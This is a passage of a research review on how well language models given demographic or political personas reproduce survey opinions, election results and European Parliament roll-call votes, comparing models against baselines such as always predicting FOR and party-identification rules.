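More detail does not always have this effect. *Navigating the digital spectrum* cites Turpin and colleagues (2025), who found that detailed personas that state a person's values were much better than short labels at producing "ideologically incongruous responses". John Davidson's biography mostly gives his age, job and circumstances, so the model has to infer most of his opinions.

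Stereotypes also appeared when the models in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* described themselves in character. The researchers counted words that were significantly more common for a group than for white or male personas, and measured how much the descriptions differed from one another. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas did worst, with descriptions that were more alike and relied more on words such as "heritage" and "identity".

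Prompt wording affected the models' self-descriptions much more than their survey answers. When a prompt in English told OLMo-2-32B to "think of" a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in another language, compared with none in the interview format. The interview format and the use of surnames both reduced stereotyped wording in all five models.

The groups with the most stereotyped descriptions did not have the worst survey fit. On the OpinionQA questions, which did not cover nonbinary or Middle Eastern personas, white personas had the poorest fit and Black personas the best. A researcher who tests models on only one of these tasks could easily misidentify which group they represent badly.

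### People whose views do not match their label

Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, calculated from Pew data that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. To represent liberals and conservatives well, a model has to be able to answer as people who hold such mixed views.

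The researchers built personas from a demographic label and a stance on one issue. They call a persona *incongruous* if people with that label are less likely than others to hold the stance, such as a liberal who wants a much larger military. They used six labels in three pairs (liberal and conservative, Black and white, male and female) and 60 stances. To exclude very rare personas, they dropped any stance that less than 5% of a group agreed with.

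Seven models wrote statements that each persona would agree with, 105,000 in all. GPT-4 then judged which of two opposite stances each statement supported, and its judgements closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200. The steerability score is the percentage of statements that supported the stance in the prompt.

| Subject of the stance | No label | Label that fits | Label that clashes |
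|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6% | 92.5% | 75.9% |
| Race | 89.3% | 89.1% | 81.2% |
| Gender | 83.8% | 82.8% | 78.1% |

On average, steerability was 9.7 percentage points lower when the label clashed with the stance than when it fitted. The gap was widest for politics, where every model had one. GPT-3.5 Turbo's steerability fell from 100% to 83.5%, and that of the weakest model, Tulu 2 7B, fell from 90.0% to 63.8%. The gap also tended to be larger for stances on which the two groups disagreed more.

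The models could write statements in favour of these political stances, and did so 91.6% of the time when the prompt gave no label. They did worse when the prompt added a label that clashed with the stance. A left-leaning default can't explain the drop, because the incongruous personas included both conservatives with liberal views and liberals with conservative ones, and such a leaning should help with one kind and hurt with the other. Liu and colleagues suggest that models overgeneralise from the label, so a model told to speak as a liberal who supports a larger military writes as if that person opposed it, as most liberals do.

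They also tested whether a model's default answers predict which side it is easier to steer toward. For each issue, they compared the side the model chose on the original Pew question, with no persona, to the side it expressed more reliably when told to. The two matched 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

That is good evidence that the default leaning does not limit a model when the prompt spells out the position. The default could have more influence in most persona studies, which give the model only a group label and leave it to infer the position. Members of the European Parliament who often vote against their group may pose the same problem as Liu and colleagues' incongruous personas, because the group's name in the prompt suggests the wrong vote.

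### What feedback tuning does to steerability and variety

Six of the seven models were versions of Llama 2, which allowed a rough comparison of training methods. Average steerability was 81.1% for models trained only to imitate good answers. It was 87.8% for those trained further with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, and 90.3% for those trained with RLHF. The developers of the RLHF models used different data, so the training method was not the only difference between the groups.

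The improvement was uneven. The table shows steerability towards some opposing stances when the prompt gave no demographic label.

| Stance in the prompt | Imitation only | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal same-sex marriage is very good for society | 71.6% | 74.4% | 87.0% |
| Legal same-sex marriage is very bad for society | 76.8% | 81.6% | 76.8% |
| Undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship | 82.0% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
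| Border security and enforcement should be the priority | 84.0% | 88.4% | 79.8% |
| The US military should be much smaller | 85.4% | 92.6% | 94.2% |
| The US military should be much larger | 87.2% | 90.4% | 96.0% |

On marriage and immigration, the imitation-only models were slightly easier to steer towards the conservative stance, while the RLHF models were 10 to 12 points easier to steer towards the liberal one. The RLHF models could be steered very well in both directions on the size of the military, so their difficulty with conservative opinions is not general. Liu and colleagues link it to controversial social issues.

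Training can also reduce steerability. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of disputes over cultural values and found that they became harder to steer towards the other. The RLHF models that Liu and colleagues tested had been through much broader training, which probably made them better at following instructions of any kind.

Models that were easier to steer produced less varied statements. Liu and colleagues measured how much the statements for one persona differed in meaning. The average distance was 0.535 for the large imitation-only model, 0.415 for the large RLHF model and 0.186 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was also the easiest to steer. The largest loss of variety they reported was 58.2%. A model like this can reliably write as a conservative who wants a smaller government, but if a researcher asks for 50 such statements,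 most will repeat the same few points.

### Which opinions go together

A simulated population can match the real one on each question and still combine opinions wrongly. Suppose half of a country wants higher taxes, half wants stricter immigration rules, and hardly anybody wants both. A model could reproduce both percentages but treat the two opinions as unrelated, and then a quarter of its simulated citizens would want both.

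In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) told Phi-3 Mini, a small model, to answer as a member of one of ten groups, including liberals, conservatives, Germans, women and old people. For each group, the model answered 193 questions 500 times each. The questions came from the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes.

For the 175 questions with ordered answers, the researchers calculated each group's average answer. For every pair of questions, they then measured how closely the averages rose and fell together across the ten groups. If the groups that value family most also respect authority most, for example, those two questions have a positive correlation. The researchers did this for both the model and the human respondents, then calculated how well the two sets of about 15,000 correlations matched.

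A perfect match on the pattern between answers would score 1. Two random halves of the human respondents scored 0.999 against each other, and shuffled data scored about 0. The personas scored 0.158, and grouping the questions into 12 broad topics raised this only to 0.240. OpinionGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned on Reddit posts from each group, matched most groups' answers to individual questions more closely than the personas did, but scored lower on the pattern between answers, at 0.090.

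Personas brought Phi-3 Mini's answers to individual questions closer to those of every group except liberals. They also made the answers less varied than the default model's, often because the model chose only one option. If Phi-3 Mini leans left by default, as most models do, a persona had the least room to improve the fit for liberals, and the loss of variety could still worsen it.

Results from one small model are weak evidence about models in general. The test also compares group averages, and the model answered each question separately, so no simulated person answered more than one. Williams and colleagues suggest generating whole questionnaires instead, with each answer depending on the ones before it. Researchers could then check whether individual simulated conservatives hold combinations of views that real conservatives hold.

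## Simulated voters and election results

A vote is easier to simulate than an opinion because it depends heavily on party loyalty, which a researcher can state in the prompt. *Representation Bias in Political Sample Simulations with Large Language Models* (2024) tested GPT on both tasks and found significantly lower accuracy for opinions, whatever the country or language. Simulating votes is therefore a fairly easy test for persona prompts, and the first results were very good.

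### American voters rebuilt from survey profiles

In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to simulate respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. They wrote a short first-person profile of each respondent covering race, gender, age, ideology, party identification, interest in politics, churchgoing and whether the person discussed politics. For 2012 and 2016, they added the person's state and feelings about the American flag. Each profile ended with an unfinished sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded how likely GPT-3 was to continue with each candidate's name.

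They call the result a "silicon sample". A model's training text comes from an unrepresentative mix of people, so its unprompted answers are a poor guide to the electorate. But V's share of the vote can be calculated from P(B), the share of people with background B, and P(V|B), the chance that such a person votes for V. Multiplying the two for every background and adding the results gives V's share. The survey supplies the right P(B), so the model only has to get P(V|B) right.

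The table compares GPT-3 with the survey. The last five rows give the percentage of people for whom GPT-3 favoured the candidate they had voted for.

| | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican share, survey | 40.4% | 47.7% | 41.2% |
| Republican share, GPT-3 | 39.1% | 43.2% | 47.2% |
| Votes matched, everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |
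| Liberals | 95% | 95% | 97% |
| Conservatives | 84% | 86% | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, yet it matched individual votes best in the 2020 election. Its errors in the vote totals had no consistent direction. It underestimated the vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 and Donald Trump in 2016, but overestimated the vote for Trump in 2020.

Liberals seem easier to simulate than conservatives partly because nearly all liberals vote Democratic, so a model that always guessed "Democrat" would score well on them. Argyle and colleagues also report a correlation that measures how well GPT-3 distinguished Republican from Democratic voters within each group, and it was lower for liberals than for conservatives in all three years.

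GPT-3 predicted the 2020 votes of independents, whose profiles named no party, little better than a coin toss would. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find these voters hard to predict. Most of GPT-3's success may therefore come from profiles that name one of two parties.

The model was also a pretrained one, davinci. Santurkar and colleagues later found that its answers were about equally close to those of very conservative and very liberal Americans. Davinci may not have had a strong default leaning, so its success doesn't show that a persona can overcome one.

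Later tests on American surveys were less encouraging. In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues had GPT-3.5 play respondents to the same survey. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's simulated averages could match the real ones, but the answers varied much less. Nearly half of the estimated effects of people's characteristics on their answers also differed significantly from those in the human data, and in a third of cases the effect ran in the opposite direction.

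### German voters in 2017

von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz (2024), in *Vox Populi, Vox AI?*, applied the same method to 1,905 people who had told the German Longitudinal Election Study how they voted in 2017. The profiles, written in German, covered demographics, religiosity, left–right position, party identification and its strength, and views on immigration and income inequality. The model was text-davinci-003, a feedback-tuned version of GPT-3.5, which completed each profile five times.

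On average, 46% of GPT-3.5's predictions matched the person's reported vote. Always predicting the most popular choice, the centre-right CDU/CSU, would have been right about 27% of the time. GPT-3.5 overestimated the Greens, the Left and non-voters, and underestimated the liberal FDP, the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) and small parties. Its totals for the CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) did not differ significantly from the survey's.

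To see how well the profiles could predict votes, the researchers also fitted a regression, a statistical model that learned from the survey how profiles relate to votes. They scored both methods with F1, which is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of a party's predicted voters who actually voted for it, and R is the share of its actual voters whom the method correctly identified.

| Party | Voted for it | Identify with it | F1, GPT-3.5 | F1, regression | F1, party-label rule |
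|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 26.9% | 28.9% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| SPD | 18.0% | 19.0% | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Greens | 11.7% | 10.1% | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| FDP | 10.3% | 5.3% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Left | 9.9% | 8.6% | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| AfD | 8.5% | 4.5% | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The last column shows how well votes could be predicted without a language model, by assuming that everyone votes for the party they identify with. It is calculated from the study's cross-table of party identification and vote. This rule would have matched about 55% of all respondents even if it got everyone without a party wrong. GPT-3.5 did worse, although its prompt included party identification. The researchers had set it to vary its answers to imitate human unpredictability, which probably reduced the number of matches.

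The rule also helps interpret the AfD's low score. Only about four in ten AfD voters said they identified with the party, compared with about two-thirds of Green voters, so AfD voters were harder to detect with any method that relies on party identification. GPT-3.5 scored below the rule by 0.20 for the AfD, 0.18 for the Greens and the Left, and 0.16 for the FDP. The sample included only 162 AfD voters, so the differences between these gaps are too small to support strong conclusions.

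The gap between GPT-3.5 and the regression was largest for the AfD, at 0.25, and no more than 0.19 for the other five parties. Part of the gap may be inflated, because the study tested the regression on the same people it was fitted to. But the profiles contained signs of an AfD vote that GPT-3.5 missed. In the survey, people who wanted to limit immigration were less likely to vote Green and more likely to vote AfD. GPT-3.5 reproduced the effect on the Green vote but not the effect on the AfD vote.

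The vote totals are better evidence of a political leaning than the F1 scores. If GPT-3.5 had only copied the party label, it would still have underestimated the FDP and the AfD, so those two errors do not require a political explanation. But it would also have slightly underestimated the Greens and the Left, and it actually overestimated both. Something other than the label moved the simulated voters to the left. This could have been a default leaning, but it could also have been crude assumptions about who votes for whom. For example, GPT-3.5 predicted that women were more likely to vote Green or Left, but the survey model did not show this effect.

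The poorer results in Germany also can't be attributed to the country or its party system, because the model, the language and the number of parties all differed from those in the American study.

### What German party supporters worry about

*Algorithmic Fidelity of Large Language Models in Generating Synthetic German Public Opinions* (Ma, Yoztyurk and colleagues, 2024) asked models an open question from the same German research programme: what is the most important problem facing Germany today? Each profile gave the respondent's age, gender, region, education, vocational training and preferred party. A classifier sorted the answers into 16 subjects, such as health or economic policy, so that the researchers could compare them with real respondents' answers.

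The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how closely the models' answers fit the real ones. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the November 2019 survey round, Llama 2 scored 0.28, Mixtral 0.29 and Gemma 0.62. Gemma mentioned COVID-19 in 42% of its answers, although the real respondents had answered before the pandemic. Mixtral's overall fit was good, but its answers for supporters of both the left-leaning Greens and the right-wing AfD varied much less than the real ones.

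Ma and colleagues then ran Llama 2 on ten survey rounds between 2019 and 2021. Groups whose members gave more varied answers were generally harder to match, so they used this pattern to work out the fit to expect for each party. Llama 2 represented supporters of the Greens and the Left better than expected, and AfD supporters worse than expected.

This result avoids a weakness of the voting study, because every simulated AfD supporter's profile named the party. But the expected fit is a rough guide, since it rests on a handful of party groups and one model. The relation was also reversed across the ten rounds. Ma and colleagues write that more varied public answers went with a poorer fit, but they report a correlation of −0.35 between variety and distance, which means that more varied answers went with a slightly better fit.

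Ma and colleagues also tested profiles with items removed. The full profile lowered the distance by 0.15 compared with a prompt that mentioned only German citizenship and the date, and leaving out the party reduced this improvement the most. When the profile gave only one trait, the model exaggerated how strongly that trait was associated with the answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association for preferred party was 0.16 among real respondents, 0.35 when the profile gave only the party, and 0.17 with the full profile. For region, it was 0.06 among real respondents, 0.42 when the profile gave only the region, and 0.15 with the full profile.

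That is a problem for the reasoning behind silicon samples, which assumes the model has learned a stable P(V|B). If the effect of being from Bavaria depends on what else the prompt mentions, the result depends partly on which items the researcher includes.

### The 2024 European elections

Most of these tests used elections held before the models' training ended, so the results could have been in the training data. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) instead tested whether models could forecast an election. They built profiles of about 26,000 eligible voters in all 27 EU countries and asked three models how each person would vote in the June 2024 European elections. They conclude that the predictions "largely fail".

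Slides by von der Heyde (2025), also titled *United in Diversity?*, describe the profiles and prompts. The profiles came from 26,047 people in a Eurobarometer survey of May and June 2023, a year before the election. Each prompt listed the main parties competing in the person's country. One version gave only age, gender, education, occupation, class and whether the person lived in an urban or rural area. The full version added four attitudes: interest in politics, left–right position, views on European integration and trust in the EU. Neither version included party identification, which had mattered most in the earlier studies.

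When given the full profile in English, GPT-4-Turbo predicted an average turnout of 83%, but the actual average was 49%. It named the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries. On average, it ranked 8% of a country's parties correctly, and in the median country it ranked none correctly. The average error in the parties' vote shares was between 7 and 15 percentage points.

Accuracy was very uneven, with better predictions for Western European countries with widely used languages than for Eastern European countries with Slavic languages. In a smaller set of countries, the researchers also prompted the model in the local language. This made the turnout predictions worse, except in Poland, where they were poor either way. English prompts gave better vote-share predictions in Germany and Sweden, while local-language prompts gave slightly better ones in France and Poland. A lack of text in the local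 language therefore can't fully explain the gap between East and West.

Removing the four attitudes made the forecasts even worse, in English and in the local languages. This fits what political scientists know about some parties. Neruda and colleagues note that voters of ANO, a Czech centrist populist party, have very mixed backgrounds, and that political cynicism predicts support for the party better than standard demographics do. A profile without such attitudes gives a model little information about who votes for ANO, whatever the model's own leaning.

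Llama 3.1 made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4-Turbo, with larger errors for turnout and smaller ones for vote shares. The third model, Mistral 7B, could not do the task. It often replied that the vote was difficult to predict, or wrote so much that its answer broke off before naming a party.

The errors were larger for parties that were neither green nor left-wing. In Germany, GPT underestimated the far right, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-Based Predictions for the European Elections Differ Greatly From Conventional Polls* (2024). A left-leaning default would produce both results, but party size is a simpler possible explanation for the first. The slides measure errors in percentage points, and a model can't underestimate a party that wins 4% of the vote by more than four points. If the green and left-wing parties were mostly small, the errors for them would tend to be smaller.

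The study also had no equivalent of the German regression. Eurobarometer had interviewed people a year before they voted, so the researchers had no record of individual votes and could compare only national totals. These data therefore can't show how well any method could have predicted votes from the same ten facts about each person.

### Newer models

Neruda and colleagues had more success with the 2021 Czech parliamentary election. They gave four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, profiles of 3,880 survey respondents. The profiles were in Czech and contained mostly demographics, with no party identification or left–right position. They report that the simulated totals had a low average error and that the models recovered the main political blocs.

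One likely reason is how they counted votes. Instead of choosing one party for each simulated respondent, the models gave the probability that the person voted and a probability for each party. Each respondent then contributed fractions of a vote. Suppose everyone in an electorate has an 8% chance of voting for a small party and a higher chance of voting for some larger one. A model that names the most likely party for each person will give the small party no votes, even if all its probability estimates are correct. Adding up the probabilities gives the small party 8% of the vote.

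Another possible reason is that the models had learned the result in training, since the election took place at least two years before their training data ended. To measure this, the researchers ran two prompts without a profile, one that asked for the result directly and one that began "I am a resident of Czechia". A low error with personas is evidence that they work only to the extent that it is lower than the error from these two baselines, because a model that had memorized the national result could repeat it for every respondent and still get the total right.

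*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (2026) gives a reason not to expect every error to favour the left. It used a 2025 German survey and had a model recommend a party to each respondent based on their views on political issues. The model recommended the AfD to 29% of them, although just under 15% had voted for it, and recommended the Left to under 2%. Most of the differences were between parties on the same side of politics. For AfD voters, the model's advice agreed especially closely with recommendations based on expert ratings of the parties.

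When a prompt stated people's opinions, the model readily matched them to the AfD but almost never to the Left. This is evidence against the idea that a model avoids naming the far right. However, advice is a different task from simulation, since many people vote for a party other than the one closest to their views.

### Telling the explanations apart

A party's voters may be hard to simulate because the party is small or new, because the profiles contain little information about them, or because the model is biased against the party. In Germany in 2017, the AfD was small and fairly new, few of its voters identified with it, and it was further to the right than any other major party. A low score for the AfD alone therefore doesn't show which of these causes produced it.

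The Greens, the FDP, the Left and the AfD each had between 8.5% and 11.7% of the votes in the 2017 sample, yet GPT-3.5 overestimated two of them and underestimated the other two. Their small size can't explain why the errors went in different directions. Small size could still explain why a party with 2% or 3% of the votes disappears from a simulation. Asking the model for probabilities, as Neruda and colleagues did, would show whether it does.

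To measure how much a profile reveals about a person's vote, researchers need a benchmark like the German regression, preferably fitted on half of the respondents and tested on the other half. If the regression also fails to identify a party's voters, the failure comes from missing information in the profiles, not from the language model.

A party's newness matters less as more text about it accumulates, so researchers can test the effect of newness by following the same party over time. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) has the data for this. It repeats the American test for 2016 and the German one for 2017 with newer open models, and adds 6,771 voters from the 2025 German election, whose survey answers are unlikely to be in the models' training data. If models represented the AfD poorly in 2017 because it was new, the gap between how well they represent it and other parties should have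 narrowed by 2025. But the AfD's vote also grew in those years, so a narrower gap would not rule out the party's size as the cause.

Showing that a political leaning causes the errors requires at least two further comparisons. One compares the model's errors with its own vote when no persona is set. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) collected such default votes from models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 and found that they leaned left in several European countries. One of the paper's two personas changed little except that the models refused more often. If a leaning causes the errors, the model should disproportionately assign the AfD voters it gets wrong to the party it chooses by default. If the model is merely confusing similar parties, it should assign them to the CDU/CSU or the FDP.

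The other comparison is between a pretrained model and its feedback-tuned version on the same profiles. Ball, Allmendinger and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space*, set up such a test with several families of models and the German election of 2021. If the pretrained model identifies AfD voters that the tuned version misses, tuning must have caused the difference. The result would not show whether tuning did this by giving the model a political leaning or by making it converge on one answer, as tuning often does.

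One country has too few parties to separate all of these causes, but the 27 countries in the European forecast together have enough. Some of their radical-right parties are large and well established, and some of their left-wing parties are small and new. A researcher could calculate how much the model over- or underestimated each party's vote, then estimate how much of that error is associated with the party's size, its age and its distance from the model's default vote. The predictions needed for this test already exist for GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 3.1.

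## Simulated votes of members of the European Parliament

Researchers can usually check a simulated election only against party totals or survey answers, but a parliament publishes how each member voted. Kreutner and colleagues used such a record to compare every simulated vote with a real one, and they also had the same models vote without a persona. Their study therefore offers some evidence on how closely the simulated votes matched the real ones, how much the personas changed the votes, and whether the models' default leaning explains the errors.

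### The votes and the prompts

The data came from HowTheyVote, a project that publishes the Parliament's voting results. The researchers used roll-call votes, the only kind for which the Parliament records each member's choice. They kept the 2024 votes that had an official press release and a debate of their own, which left 47 proposals, including the Artificial Intelligence Act, the Nature Restoration Law and a resolution on adding abortion to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The 710 members cast 27,770 votes on them, about 77% FOR, 17% AGAINST and 6% ABSTENTION. The study ignores members who did not vote, since nobody records their reasons.

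The four models were Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 72 billion. The researchers picked Llama because its training data ended before the first vote, held on 16 January 2024, so it should not have learned the results. Qwen's developer has not published a cut-off date. The researchers think any results in Qwen's training data are unlikely to have helped it, because it did slightly worse than Llama.

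Each persona had two versions. One was a short list of attributes, as in the Charles Goerens example. The other was Llama 70B's summary of the member's English Wikipedia article.

The proposals were harder to describe because a title such as "Driving licences" gives little information, the full legal texts were too long for the models, and press releases mostly presented the benefits. The researchers instead used the speeches that each group's representative gave before the vote. They machine-translated and shuffled the speeches, and replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups with placeholders. The speeches averaged nearly 1,500 characters and made up most of the prompt.

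One of the speeches usually came from the member's own group, so a model that could recognize which one would have good evidence of how the member voted. The study is therefore a weaker test of whether a model can work out a group's position from the proposal alone.

The model either answered with a vote immediately or wrote out its reasoning first. It answered three times for each member and proposal, and all three votes were the same in 87.1% of cases.

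### How the score works

The researchers scored the predictions with weighted F1. The F1 score, also used in the German voting study, combines precision (the share of predictions that were right) with recall (the share of real cases found). The researchers calculated it separately for FOR, AGAINST and ABSTENTION, then averaged the three scores in proportion to how often members chose each option.

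Such a score means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline always predicts FOR, the most common vote. If a share p of a group's votes are FOR, this rule has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 score for FOR is 2p / (1 + p). It scores 0 on the other two options because it never predicts them. Its weighted F1 score is therefore p times its FOR score, or 2p² / (1 + p).

For a group that votes FOR 94% of the time, the rule scores 2 × 0.94² / 1.94, or about 0.91. For a group that votes FOR 30% of the time, it scores 0.18 / 1.3, or about 0.14. The rule scores much higher on the first group even though it uses no information about either. Over all members, it scores 0.666.

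Because FOR is so common, weighted F1 can also favour a less informative simulation. With Wikipedia personas and no reasoning, Qwen 7B voted FOR 95.1% of the time and had a weighted F1 of 0.712. With reasoning, it voted FOR 83.7% of the time, correctly predicted more of the abstentions and raised its F1 for AGAINST from 0.22 to 0.28. Its weighted F1 still fell to 0.697.

### Overall accuracy

Llama 70B scored highest, at 0.793, with attribute personas and reasoning. Qwen 72B scored 0.789 with the same prompt. The small models scored between 0.670 and 0.728, and the worst of them was hardly better than always predicting FOR.

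With attribute personas, reasoning raised Llama 70B's score from 0.772 to 0.793 and Llama 8B's from 0.687 to 0.728. Reasoning helped less with Wikipedia personas, a statistically significant difference for both Llama models. For the Qwen models, neither persona type nor reasoning had a significant effect.

The researchers also checked the group line, the position that most of a group's members took on a proposal. Seven groups and 47 proposals gave 329 group lines, and the best run predicted 284 of them (86.3%) correctly. Always predicting FOR would have been right for about 72%. Fourteen of the lines were abstentions, which the model never predicted. It got 90.2% of the others right.

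Kreutner and colleagues added two tougher baselines that didn't use personas. Each classified the speech by a group's spokesperson as for or against the proposal, then assigned that position to all the group's members. One used BERT, a small older language model that the researchers had trained on 15,389 earlier speeches, and scored 0.762. The other used Llama 70B without extra training and scored 0.755. Both had an advantage because they were given the group each speech came from. Even so, their scores show that most of the persona's overall lead over the FOR rule could be achieved using the speeches without a persona.

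### Results by group

The table compares the best Llama run with always predicting FOR and with Llama 70B's reading of the spokesperson's speech. The percentages in the second column come from solving the formula above for p.

| Group | Votes FOR | Always FOR | Persona | Gain over always FOR | Speech reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 66% | 0.521 | 0.711 | 0.190 | 0.625 |
| S&D | 94% | 0.909 | 0.924 | 0.015 | 0.885 |
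| Greens/EFA | 84% | 0.768 | 0.867 | 0.099 | 0.820 |
| Renew | 93% | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.001 | 0.873 |
| EPP | 84% | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.042 | 0.772 |
| ECR | 45% | 0.283 | 0.592 | 0.309 | 0.535 |
| ID | 30% | 0.135 | 0.529 | 0.394 | 0.568 |

The personas fitted ID and ECR worst, as appendix B of the paper states. But they also improved most for these two groups on the baseline of always predicting FOR. For Renew they did not improve on it at all, so Renew's score of 0.900 is not evidence that the model can represent a liberal politician.

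The gains are not directly comparable, because a group that starts at 0.901 has little room to improve. The persona closed 46% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score for ID, 43% for both ECR and the Greens, and 40% for GUE/NGL. By this measure, the far right no longer stands out. The smallest gains are for the EPP, S&D and Renew, where the remaining errors mostly come from members who vote differently from their group.

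The FOR rule is also an unfairly weak baseline for ID, because it predicts an option that most ID members did not choose. A rule that always predicted AGAINST would do better. If 55% of ID votes were AGAINST, that rule would score 0.39, and the persona's gain would shrink from 0.39 to 0.14. For ECR, no more than 55% of the votes can have been AGAINST, so the persona scored at least 0.20 higher than the AGAINST rule would.

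For ID, reading the spokesperson's speech worked better than using the persona, at 0.568 against 0.529. The persona prompt normally included the same speech, but without a label. Llama therefore often failed to connect an ID member with the position ID's spokesperson had set out, or ignored it. The gap is small, though, and depends on the model and the prompt. Llama 70B scored 0.560 for ID when it did not reason first, and Qwen 72B scored 0.574 with reasoning and 0.578 without.

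The ID result also qualifies Kreutner and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning first helps most with personas whose votes differ from the default model's. With attribute personas, both large models fitted ECR and GUE/NGL better when they reasoned first, but fitted ID slightly worse.

### Abstentions and divided groups

Part of ID's low score comes from the models' trouble predicting abstentions, which has little to do with how well they understand the far right. ID's group line was to abstain on at least eight of the 47 proposals, more than for any other group, and Llama almost never predicted an abstention. Qwen 72B predicted more, but only about 13% of its predicted abstentions were correct, and it identified fewer than 10% of the actual ones.

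Mislabeling abstentions can lower a model's score considerably. Suppose a group votes 30% FOR, 50% AGAINST and 20% ABSTENTION, and a model gets every FOR and AGAINST vote right but labels every abstention AGAINST. Its precision for AGAINST is 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, which gives an F1 score of 0.83. The weighted F1 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.83 + 0.2 × 0, or about 0.72. A model could therefore predict all of this group's support and opposition correctly and still score well below Llama's result for the Greens.

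Kreutner and colleagues suggest three reasons for the missing abstentions. First, Llama classed only about 1% of the speeches as neutral, so the prompts contained hardly any arguments for abstaining. Second, abstaining is often tactical. Most of the real abstentions came from groups that usually oppose the majority and are freer to abstain than a governing coalition, which needs its votes. Third, real members have careers to protect, unlike simulated ones. They may abstain when their national party and their European group disagree, because the party controls whether they can stand again and the group influences their career in the Parliament.

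ID was also the least united of the groups, which makes its members' votes harder to predict. The simulated groups and national parties were slightly more united than the real ones. The median variance of votes was 0.08 within simulated groups and 0.10 within real ones. For national parties, it was 0.11 in the simulation and 0.13 in the real votes.

### Which personal details helped

The researchers then removed attributes to see which ones the predictions depended on. To save computing time, they did this only with Llama 8B. The table shows the overall score and the scores for four of the groups.

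| Persona | Overall | GUE/NGL | Renew | ECR | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.681 | 0.527 | 0.883 | 0.382 | 0.222 |
| Name and political group | 0.718 | 0.615 | 0.896 | 0.417 | 0.302 |
| Name and national party | 0.722 | 0.609 | 0.867 | 0.483 | 0.441 |
| All attributes | 0.728 | 0.618 | 0.888 | 0.436 | 0.411 |

Adding only the national party to the name gave almost the same overall score as adding all the personal details. Country, birthplace and gender made almost no difference, and age slightly lowered the score. The importance of the national party agrees with research on the real Parliament, which finds that members are accountable first to their national party. Llama's written reasoning also mentioned the national party most often, in 51% of cases, compared with 31% for the European group. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so the changes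 in score are better evidence.

For the far right, the choice of label mattered much more than the overall scores suggest. Naming the European group raised ID's score by only 0.08, while naming the national party raised it by 0.22. For both ID and ECR, the national party alone did better than the full list of attributes. One plausible reason is that the training text contains far more about parties such as Italy's Lega than about the European groups they sat in. A study that tells a model only to answer as "a member of Identity and Democracy" would therefore probably underestimate how well the model can represent that group's members.

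The model also seems to have had less information about individual members on the right. When the prompt gave only a name, Llama 8B's reasoning mentioned the correct group at least once for 55% of Green members, but for only 9% of ECR members and 9% of ID members. This measure is rough, since a model may have learned a politician's group without mentioning it. Missing information also doesn't fully explain which groups were hard to predict, since the figure for Renew was only 16% and its votes were among the easiest to predict. Renew's members nearly always voted FOR, so a model could predict their votes without any information about them. Missing information hurts predictions more for a group that often votes AGAINST.

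Increasing model size improved the scores of the poorly fitted groups most. With all attributes and reasoning, moving from Llama 8B to Llama 70B raised the score by 0.12 for ID and 0.16 for ECR, but by only 0.02 for S&D and 0.01 for Renew.

### Votes with no persona

To see how the models voted by default, Kreutner and colleagues gave them the same speeches with the standard "helpful assistant" instruction. Llama 70B and Qwen 72B both voted FOR on 43 of the 47 proposals, and Llama 8B on 46. Qwen 7B voted FOR on 39, abstained on five and voted against three. The first three models were closest to the group lines of S&D and Renew, and Qwen 7B was closest to the Greens. The researchers see this as further evidence of the progressive, left-of-centre leaning that earlier studies had found.

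The default votes show how far the personas moved the model. The study lists every group line next to the one that Llama 70B's personas produced in the best run. The next table counts these lines for the three worst-fitted groups, and each count is accurate to within one. All three groups start from the same default of 43 votes FOR.

| Group | Real line FOR | Simulated line FOR | Real AGAINST, simulated FOR | Real FOR, simulated AGAINST |
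|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUE/NGL | 31 | 40 | 5 | 0 |
| ECR | 21 | 30 | 8 | 1 |
| ID | 13 | 11 | 0 | 7 |

GUE/NGL personas differed little from the default. They supported 40 proposals, while the real group supported 31. Their errors included votes on aid for Ukraine, criminal penalties for breaking EU sanctions, and the sharing of health data across the EU. In one example from the paper, Llama plays a Sinn Féin member who had voted against the Nature Restoration Law, but it argues at length for the law and calls it "a crucial step".

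ECR personas moved much further, but not far enough to match the real group. In eight of their errors, they voted for proposals that the group had opposed, such as new rules on the energy performance of buildings, fluorinated gases and wastewater.

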